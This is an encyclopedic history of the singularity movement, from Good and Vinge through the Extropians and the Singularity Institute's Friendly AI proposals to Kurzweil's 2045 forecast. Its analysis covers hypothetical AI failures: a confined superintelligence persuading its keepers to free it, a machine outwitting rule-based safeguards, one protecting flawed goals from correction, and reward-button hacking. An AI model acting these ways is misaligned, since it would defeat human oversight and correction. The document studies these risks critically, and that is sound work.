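# Singularity University and the Singularity Movement

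## The idea of a singularity and its first followers, 1965 to 1999

The singularity movement was a community of futurists who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, perhaps within their own lifetimes, and change to then become too fast for people to foresee. It produced two main institutions. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000, first aimed to hasten the transition but soon turned to making it safe for people. Singularity University was a school that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded in 2008 to prepare leaders for fast-moving technology.

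The singularity is the expected point at which superhuman intelligence or accelerating technology makes the human future unpredictable. The idea is much older than either institution. A statistician supplied its central argument in the 1960s, and a science-fiction writer named it in the 1980s. By then, a small circle of Californian enthusiasts was forming that would take both of them seriously.

### Good's argument

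Irving John Good was a British statistician who had spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park alongside the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1965 he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous fits in one paragraph. Laid out in steps, it runs:

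1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
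5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good supports only with the word "unquestionably". The first two steps are close to true by definition, and it is hard to deny that a machine better than everyone at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. But it doesn't follow that the improvements continue. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, and then stops. If *k* is above 1, the series grows until it meets some physical limit. In an essay, Eliezer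 Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Singularity Institute, states the condition in nearly this form and claims that *k* does exceed 1.

People who quote the paragraph almost always leave out the proviso about docility, along with the paper's opening sentence, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The omissions make Good's forecast about inventions sound cheerful, when the full text sounds more worried. On Barrat's reading, Good thought that war, pollution and the nuclear arms race had become too much for unaided human thinking, and he also saw that people might not be able to control the machine. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

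Others had anticipated parts of Good's argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry back to Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage to take control. He also finds an early version of Good's mechanism in 1959. Good's thinking was also prompted by work for IBM, which in 1960 asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. He came to think that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he dated the talks behind the paper to October 1962 and January 1963.

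### Vinge's singularity

Good never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea the next year in *Omni*, a popular science magazine. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his claim that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He saw this as a problem for science fiction writers, because a writer who believed it could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead.

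Vinge later found one earlier use of the word. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, only faster. For Vinge, the essential point was that technology would create something smarter than people.

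Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

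The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady pace for decades. Vinge concluded from this trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

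Vinge was more open than many later enthusiasts about how this could fail. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. Vinge acknowledged that if this second minority was right, there might never be a singularity, and the sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s.

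Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result of the singularity, and added that it might not be the scariest, given how people treat animals. He did not believe the obvious precautions would work. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers could do several years of thinking in a few minutes of their time, and would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Because of the same competition, he thought a legal ban would merely guarantee that someone else developed the technology first.

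The claim that "if it can happen, it will" depends on this last argument, which Vinge asserted more than he showed. The only bans he mentioned come from fiction. Still, he thought people could do more than wait. Even the largest avalanche starts with small things, he wrote, and people remained free to set the initial conditions. He had hoped that strengthening human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than pure AI. By the end of the paper he said only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers had warned him that intelligence amplification could create a sinister elite.

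### Three meanings of one word

As the word "singularity" spread, people began to use it for different claims. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a stronger version.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version holds that this acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil among the advocates of accelerating change.

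Vinge's event horizon is the idea that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before it. In its strong form, the idea is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

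The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop, in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong version adds that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, and that the process runs at the speed of electronics until it produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

The three core claims support one another, but their strong versions contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecaster contradicts the strong event horizon claim by making a prediction at all, and the strong intelligence explosion claim by assuming that superhuman designers will work at the same pace as human engineers.

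Yudkowsky was a party to this dispute, since he places himself in the third school, and his categories fit claims better than people. He lists only Vinge under the event horizon, but in his 1993 paper Vinge also describes ever more intelligent entities creating their successors on ever shorter time scales, and he credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway".

A person can hold one of these views and doubt another. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers from the Extropians' own organisation, the Extropy Institute, Krieger, Forste and colleagues accept accelerating change. They reason that agriculture feeds more people, which puts more brains to work and brings the next discovery sooner. They expect the growth to slow eventually as it nears physical limits such as the speed of light, and they call the period of fastest progress before then the "singularity".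 They doubt Vinge's version because, if the singularity is just the point past which nobody can say anything useful about the future, it should recede as the years pass: "the horizon moves with us".

Vinge would presumably reply that this horizon is getting closer. He said that science-fiction writers had once placed their unimaginable futures millions of years away, but by 1993 were running into the unknowable "soon". This evidence comes from only one profession, and he admitted that a related impression, that radical ideas now spread much faster, might just be him losing his imagination with age. Yudkowsky complained that the peak-of-progress definition was only a definition and contained no argument.

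### The Extropians

Members of the Extropians, the first organised group to make the singularity part of its outlook, wrote that FAQ. The Extropians were a Californian circle of transhumanists, people who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Max More (originally Max O'Connor) and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Morrow coined the title word as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More (2001), a glossary of the group's vocabulary, defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, life, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. Nobody could measure such a thing, and the word served mainly as a slogan.

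The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and schemes for new social systems. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that it started the social network that led to an e-mail list in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. Members subscribed to five principles, whose initials formed the slogan "Best do it so!": boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

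The Extropians' politics were libertarian. Goertzel describes More's creed as a mix of the novelist Ayn Rand's hostility to the state and Nietzsche's wish to go beyond conventional morality, and the FAQ's reading list includes Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. A 1995 cover story in The Observer described a lifestyle as well as a philosophy, with T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and new names that members chose for themselves. More's glossary jokingly gives "a hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians.

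They took death seriously, and many arranged for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the body after death in the hope that later technology can repair and revive it. "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you," the FAQ says, and the worst is dying without being frozen. These arrangements help explain their interest in when technology would take off.

The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess and supports it with a calculation. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that fire at most 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. A desktop chip of 1998 processed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy roughly 100 complete computers, which together processed 2 × 10¹² bits per second, or 1/50,000 of the brain's rate. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, closing the gap takes sixteen doublings,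 or 32 years. The cost of hiring an engineer would then buy computing power equal to a brain's in about 2030.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares raw capacity and leaves out the software, which Vinge expected to be tricky enough to delay self-aware machines until hardware was well past the human level. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's capacity. The estimates of the two minorities at the 1992 workshop differed by a factor of ten million, which at one doubling every two years changes the date when hardware reaches the human level by about 46 years.

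The singularity was one of many interests for the Extropians, and it appears in the FAQ as question 24, well after uploading and cryonics. In 1991 one member, Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" for a person who believes that a singularity will come. An early definition was one who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". The word was slow to catch on, and ten years later More still listed it among the obvious terms he had yet to add to his glossary.

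Believers of this kind had little to do except read the magazine, argue on the list about 2030 or 2035, and wait. But anyone who accepted Vinge's whole argument had a reason to do more, because he had said that nobody could stop the event and also that small early choices might decide how it went. Yudkowsky did so. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, quotes his recollection that he had decided to build a singularitarian movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word, and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto dated 1 January 2000, redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

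## The Singularity Institute and the aim of a friendly transition, 2000 to 2005

Yudkowsky's new definition of a singularitarian was based on working toward the singularity rather than predicting it. Anyone who did that work could qualify, largely regardless of what they expected the singularity to look like.

### The Singularitarian Principles

The manifesto contains nine principles. In an early draft Yudkowsky tried to make each one a strict test that would apply even to an AI, but most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. Only four survived as definitions:

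- Singularity. The goal is a future with greater-than-human intelligence. Opinions about that future can differ widely. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the planet to become a computer.
- Activism. The duty to act comes in degrees. Helping when a chance turns up scores 25% on this principle, looking for chances scores 50%, and planning and creating them scores 80%.
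- Ultratechnology. The singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. Religious motives are acceptable as long as they stay out of the engineering.
- Globalism. A singularitarian wants the event for everyone. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind first and leave everybody else behind wants a singularity but isn't a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian.

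The definition of the movement did not yet include a commitment to safety. Globalism required people to share the fate of the rest of humanity, whether that fate was good or bad, so a person who expected the singularity to exterminate the human race could still qualify if they expected to die as well.

The remaining five principles describe what singularitarians usually think, but a member could reject any of them. Apotheosis is the hope of endless growth for every human being. Intelligence is the view that better thinking leads to better moral judgement. Independence means that each singularitarian pursues the goal as their own and does not have to obey anyone, including Yudkowsky and the Institute.

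The last two principles, Solidarity and Nonsuppression, contain most of the practical argument. Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He thought someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could only choose which came first. The weapon he feared most was nanotechnology, building machines at the scale of molecules, which he thought would inevitably lead to a short global war, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would mean more deaths, since about 150,000 people die every day.

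Nonsuppression rules out holding nanotechnology back for this reason. Like Vinge, Yudkowsky thought a ban would only hand the technology to others, in this case rogue states and terrorists. A campaign to regulate nanotechnology would also make it easier to regulate AI. And since some futurists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, they and the supporters of AI could sabotage each other until neither side made progress.

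The argument for speed is incomplete. An intelligence can have a conscience, but the first superintelligence might not, and it would then be a superweapon itself. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. Few people outside the movement would have agreed, and his own emphasis soon changed.

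### An institute to build it

Yudkowsky also wrote *The Plan to Singularity* in 2000. It describes itself as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity, and in it he promised to spend his life making that future real. A note he added later says that much of the plan had become obsolete since July 2000, when the Singularity Institute was founded. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the institute, which aimed to speed up the arrival of AI, specifically a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself until it passed the human level.

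A year after its founding, the Institute was still tiny, and Yudkowsky was its only available expert on making AI safe. He also expected to be its lead researcher once it began to write code. He couldn't sign a confidentiality agreement with any other AI project, because what he learned there might end up in the Institute's own design. He hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign such agreements and advise those projects.

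The movement operated mostly by e-mail, and its meeting place was a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four". The name comes from a scale of how advanced a future a person can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky also uses the scale in the Principles, where he puts Luddites at minus two. The manifesto kept changing as people discussed it. In a message to the Extropians' list on 11 October 2000, Yudkowsky asked for a reader's opinion of the Principles and, after looking through them again, remarked that they needed revision. In the revised text, from April 2001, he admits that he had changed his mind about something fundamental.

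### Why greater intelligence was no longer enough

In the revised Principles, Yudkowsky recalls that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", in a form people could recognise as kindness and love. He still thought the first part was probably true, but now called the second part unknown. Within about eight months of founding the Institute, he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and by June 2001 he had written a book-length answer, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In it he also gives the fullest account of his earlier view, writing that for a year or two he had relied entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, meaning moral truths that any mind could discover by reasoning.

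The earlier view seems to have rested on two arguments. The first was that people in the past got moral questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the arguments that would have corrected them. A greater mind would think of more arguments, so its moral judgement should be better than any human's.

The other works like a wager. It assumes that either there is an objective morality or nothing matters. If nothing matters, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect a decision. If there is an objective morality, the best plan is to build a mind that can discover it. Even a very small probability of objective morality would then be enough to justify the project.

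The first argument shows at most that a superintelligence would *know* what is right. It would need some further reason to care. People can find no fault in an argument for giving their money away and still not do so.

The wager leaves out a third possibility, that there is no objective morality but people's lives still matter. If *p* is the probability that objective morality exists, *V* is the value of a mind that discovers and acts on it, and *L* is the loss if an indifferent mind destroys what people care about, then the expected value of going ahead under the wager is *pV*, which is positive however small *p* is. Including the third possibility changes the expected value to *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If *p* is 0.1 and *L* is as large as *V*, the result is −0.8*V*, which counts strongly against the project.

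Yudkowsky's account of how his own view changed is similar but doesn't use algebra. He first noticed that a mind might need to start with some particular content to discover even an objective morality. While thinking about what that content should be, he found that he could suppose objective morality was impossible and still consider some outcomes better than others.

The new view is that someone has to design benevolence into the machine, and the argument for it starts from evolution. Human traits such as selfishness, resentment and the love of power are complicated mental machinery that natural selection built over millions of years. They wouldn't appear by themselves in a program's source code, which makes a Hollywood-style robot rebellion less likely. But kindness is also complicated machinery, so it wouldn't appear by itself either.

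Yudkowsky's example of the resulting carelessness was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky thought there had been a tiny but real chance, given what people knew at the time, that Eurisko would improve itself without limit when Lenat first switched it on. Nothing in its design would have made it friendly if it had. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk, whereas scientists on the Manhattan Project had written a paper on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

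This second argument is stronger than the first, but it shows only that an undesigned machine would be indifferent. For that indifference to threaten everyone, the machine must also become enormously powerful before anyone can correct it. Yudkowsky recommended planning for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and defended this as ordinary engineering caution. In his comparison, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer should assume ten times as much, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. This is a fair reason to prepare for a very fast rise, but it does not support his belief that such a rise was the most likely course of events.

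The Institute still aimed to create a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky argued that a friendly one should arrive soon after computers became fast enough to run it. He reasoned that faster hardware reduces the skill needed to build an AI. With enough computing power, a good hacker could build one alone, or someone could build one by accident, and neither would be likely to have studied safety. Building a friendly AI would still require understanding, however fast the hardware was, so waiting would help careless developers more than careful ones.

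Yudkowsky rejected "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal that people give up the most dangerous technologies, for the same reason. He answered that humanity had no "we" capable of giving anything up, and that anyone who believed otherwise should first try giving up nuclear weapons. The Institute's successor now takes nearly the opposite position and wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

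### A harmless goal in a powerful machine

The scenario people raised most often with Yudkowsky was some version of a machine that puts its task above everything else. In his example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process.

Suppose an AI is a program on one desktop computer, and its only goal is to find a proof. It searches until someone switches it off, and the worst result is wasted electricity. Now suppose the same program can design and build its own hardware. With invented numbers, say existing computers give it a 99% chance of finding the proof, and converting the solar system into computing hardware would raise this to 99.9%. Because its goal counts only the proof, the program values the first plan at 0.99 and the second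 at 0.999, so it chooses the second even though the gain is tiny. If the goal also counted the destruction of humanity as a loss of even 0.01 on the same scale, the second plan would be worth 0.989, and the program would choose the first.

Both machines have the same goal. The weak one's lack of concern for people makes no difference, because no plan available to it would hurt them.

Yudkowsky explains the failure as a loss of context. A mathematician wants the proof for the sake of other things, such as having someone to show it to, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. That context disappears when a programmer takes something people want only as a means and makes it the machine's final goal. In his own design, solving the problem would be one step in fulfilling a person's request, so a step that destroyed the person would count as a mistake.

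In 2001 Yudkowsky was confident that such a mistake wouldn't take anyone by surprise. He argued that a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that this was unfriendly, and that if errors of this type were a serious problem, many smaller ones would turn up in the laboratory first. This argument is plausible when the machine has the right final goal and merely fails to foresee the consequences of a plan, but it is much weaker when the final goal itself is wrong. The machine then has no reason to treat the harm as an error, and tests on a weak version may not reveal the problem, as with the desktop program. Yudkowsky said that giving a machine such a goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but by 2004 he was describing the same failure as one that capable people could easily cause.

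Others were also writing about the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. By 2004 Yudkowsky's examples included a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips.

### What a Friendly AI would need

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that acts in ways people would call benevolent and continues to do so however intelligent it becomes. He thought it was hopeless to try the obvious approach of giving the machine a list of prohibitions, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories.

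People who write a list of rules for a machine can't foresee every situation, and they will almost certainly get something wrong. A machine that only obeys can't notice the error. If a rule also conflicts with the machine's other goals, the programmers need a second rule to stop it removing the first, and then more rules to stop it looking for ways around both. They then have to fear every increase in the machine's ability. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". Any safeguard that depends on the machine not being smart enough to get around it will fail once the machine becomes smart enough.

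He therefore divided the work into three problems: content (the right decision in a given case), acquisition (how the machine learns to make such decisions), and structure (what makes it want to learn). He observed that most people argue about content, but he argued that structure should come first because a machine with good structure could recover from mistakes in its content.

The next difficulty is that a machine able to rewrite its own program can also rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky advised against trying to prevent this. He argued that a machine judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, so if it wants to benefit people, it will reject a change that would make it stop wanting to. Similarly, Gandhi could have decided to become evil, but he had no wish to because he cared about people and could see that they would be hurt.

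However, the same argument applies to a machine with bad goals. If its makers have told it to maximise the wrong thing, it will protect that goal from correction just as firmly. Yudkowsky saw this, and listed the preservation of current goals among the tendencies that a designer must avoid. The machine has to resist corruption while still accepting repair, and much of the book is an attempt to get both at once. The proposal has three layers:

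1. The machine treats its goals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself, in the way that a map describes a territory. When a programmer types "You have been Friendly", the machine takes this as evidence about what friendliness is. It then has a reason to want corrections, because they make its beliefs more accurate.
2. It learns how the programmers reach their judgements as well as the judgements themselves. If they later turn out to have reasoned badly, it can work out what they should have concluded.
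3. It understands itself as something that fallible people made. A programmer might type "Fierndly" by accident, hold a false belief, or design the whole system on a mistaken theory. In each case the machine asks what the programmers were trying to do and repairs itself accordingly.

Other precautions were more ordinary. A young AI was never to hide its thoughts from its programmers, even if it expected them to panic, because their panic would probably be justified. Before anyone trusted the finished machine, it would have to make good decisions in "wisdom tournaments" with half its mind switched off, false information in its memory and deliberate faults in its code.

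This design existed only on paper and was rather loose. Making goals uncertain and open to evidence is an improvement on fixed rules, but the machine must already interpret the evidence in roughly the right way, and the programmers have to get that interpreting part right too. Yudkowsky called his conclusions about the third layer very tentative. He expected the safety work to take less than a tenth of the effort of building the AI, and he later dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as completely obsolete.

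### Whose wishes the machine should follow

In 2001, the provisional answer was that the machine should follow each person's wishes about their own life. It would try to prevent involuntary pain and death, and to grant requests that didn't harm others. At the extreme, Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that ran all the matter in human space like a computer's operating system. Killing someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and people could otherwise do as they liked.

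By 2004 Yudkowsky had a different answer and was more pessimistic about the undertaking. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) compares Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", which requires only that someone find a few methods that work and combine them without understanding why. He now thought it was harder to build a machine that would pursue what its makers meant at all than to choose something good for it to do. But a project that solved every technical problem could still fail by choosing the wrong goal, so he set out the goal he would choose.

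His explanation begins with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A gives him what he asked for and doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the choice that Fred would make if he knew the facts his "volition". The proposal is to have the machine work out the volition of all humankind, which he summarises as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and to act on that. The forecast involves several changes to the people whose wishes it predicts:

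- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when the real reason is hatred. If Fred would be horrified at the plan once his hatred had faded, then the killing is not part of his volition.
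- They have grown up further together, since people form their values in company and not alone in padded cells.

The machine then looks for points on which these extrapolated people agree. It weighs preferences by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Where the forecast is too uncertain because people haven't yet decided what they want to become, the machine leaves the options open.

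Yudkowsky knew how easily a forecast of this sort could go wrong, so he built in a bias towards doing nothing. He wanted it to take much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves turn out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can understand, that is probably a reason not to destroy existing cheesecake, but not a reason to fill the world with it. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop or call a programmer, so that the failure is visible and safe.

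The proposal answers a serious objection to simple obedience, that people ask for things they will regret. It replaces what people say with what a machine predicts they would say, and the further the prediction goes, the less anyone can check it. The order of the steps also matters, because Fred may become a different person if he gains knowledge before losing his hatred than if he loses the hatred first. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation done the way people would wish, but the machine needs a starting method to find out what they would wish, and the programmers have to supply it.

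### Objections

Many people doubted that anyone could specify friendliness in advance, since moralities differ and programmers have prejudices they don't know about. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who describes a machine misunderstanding its instructions relies on the audience to agree that the result is horrible. If 95% of people would rather not see an AI exterminate humanity, he argued, programmers have at least a goal to work toward. He thought a hidden prejudice would be an error that the mature machine could find in its own code and remove.

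This reply works for extinction, which people agree about, but is much weaker on questions they disagree about, such as how far to protect people from their own choices. He admitted that such questions remained and expected individual consent to settle most of them. The machine can remove hidden prejudices only if it can identify them as prejudices, and it learned what counts as a prejudice from the same programmers.

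A simpler rival approach was to skip the theory and train a machine to make people happy. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiling faces. If its makers instead pressed a reward button whenever it pleased them, it might fill the same space with ever larger records of its own reward. Real happiness and its outward signs go together in training, so the machine can't learn from it which of them its makers care about. Better examples could help separate the two where somebody had thought of a difference, but a powerful machine might find other differences.

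The hardest question was political, because a handful of people, with money from two donors, intended to build something that might govern the future of everyone alive. Yudkowsky's answer to the question of who they were to decide what friendliness was: "Absolutely nobody!" He intended the finished machine to take no orders from its programmers and to give their morality no more weight than anyone else's. He proposed to base its values on what human beings have in common. Selfish wishes would largely cancel out across humanity, because each person's selfishness favours someone different, whereas wishes for fairness would add up. If one child wants the whole candy bar and the other wants to split it, the fair answer is still half each, not three-quarters for the greedy one.

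Some critics added that no truly friendly machine would accept so much power. Yudkowsky thought they were applying a rule made for humans. In his view, people are right to distrust anyone who gathers power, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, but a machine without that tendency could hold great power without ruling anybody.

These replies explain why the programmers might not benefit unfairly, but not who gave them permission to proceed. Someone still had to choose the first version of the procedure, decide that it was ready and switch it on, and those people would have the ordinary human weaknesses that Yudkowsky described. In 2004 he warned against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's true volition while that person protests. He thought the danger didn't carry over to machines, since "genies ain't human", but humans would still have to vouch for the machine.

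He also didn't want any outside body to check their work. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded strict but didn't work, and he preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get safety right. He also argued against regulation on the grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works well as a way of running a society. A critic could have made the same objection to the Institute. Bill Hibbard, one of its early opponents, was still making a related point in 2017. On his notes page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he argued that a set of AI principles then in circulation should require developers to be open about the purpose and means of advanced systems.

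## Kurzweil's book and the Singularity Summits, 2005 to 2012

By 2004 Yudkowsky had written a detailed account of what a friendly machine should do, but few people outside his circle had read it. The wider public learned about the singularity from Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in his 2005 book that it would come in 2045 and described it far more optimistically than Yudkowsky had. From 2006 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's yearly conference.

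### A book for the general reader

Kurzweil came to forecasting through his work as an inventor. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers can't get them to work. He began to chart how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, so he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. By the 1990s he had turned the charts into a theory, which *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) sets out in more than 600 pages. Max More of the Extropians was one of the experts who checked the text, which includes dialogues with Bill Gates. The Los Angeles Times soon reported the book's predicted date for the Singularity in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

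Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". This is accelerating change, one of three meanings of the term that Yudkowsky would later separate. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines, live as long as they wish, and by 2100 have a nonbiological intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. He also calls himself a singularitarian, by which he means someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. This definition doesn't require any action, whereas Yudkowsky's manifesto had required it five years earlier.

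Most of Kurzweil's argument depends on the claim that people misjudge exponential growth. In his parable, lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner goes on holiday while they cover less than 1% of the water, thinking it is safe to leave. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. Kurzweil thinks most experts make the same mistake, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

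Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to progress as a whole. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he argues, the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about 20,500 years (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024)), while smooth acceleration gives about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress". His case is much stronger for the price of computing, which can be measured.

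### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Moore's law describes only one part of this trend. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traces the price of computation back to the machines that processed the 1890 United States census, and counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue the trend. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the pressure to find a replacement led to transistors, which continued the trend with their own S-curve.

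Kurzweil answers the common objection that no exponential lasts by arguing that a new technology takes over as each one's S-curve flattens. He accepts that physics ultimately limits computation, but thinks we won't reach those limits until late this century. His argument depends on each successor arriving in time. Five successes in a row are decent evidence for a sixth, but much weaker evidence for an unbroken run to 2045.

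The law's scope is also rather flexible, because any technology that fails to improve exponentially can be said not to be an information technology yet. When critics asked why razors had gone from one blade to four without reaching eight, Kurzweil replied that shavers are not "(yet)" an information technology. He thought medicine had recently become one because researchers could now read the genome.

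### The dates 2029 and 2045

The calculation behind 2045 is simple. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed it from the book's page references in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015):

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. By then the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together.
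4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new machines will then add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.
5. The change in the early 2030s is not yet profound enough to be a singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s is.

The date depends almost entirely on the last step. AI Impacts found no reason to set the threshold at machines a billion times as powerful as humanity rather than at machines equal to humanity. A billion makes some sense as an upper bound, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but it is arbitrary as a best guess. A threshold of a thousand would have given an earlier date from the same data.

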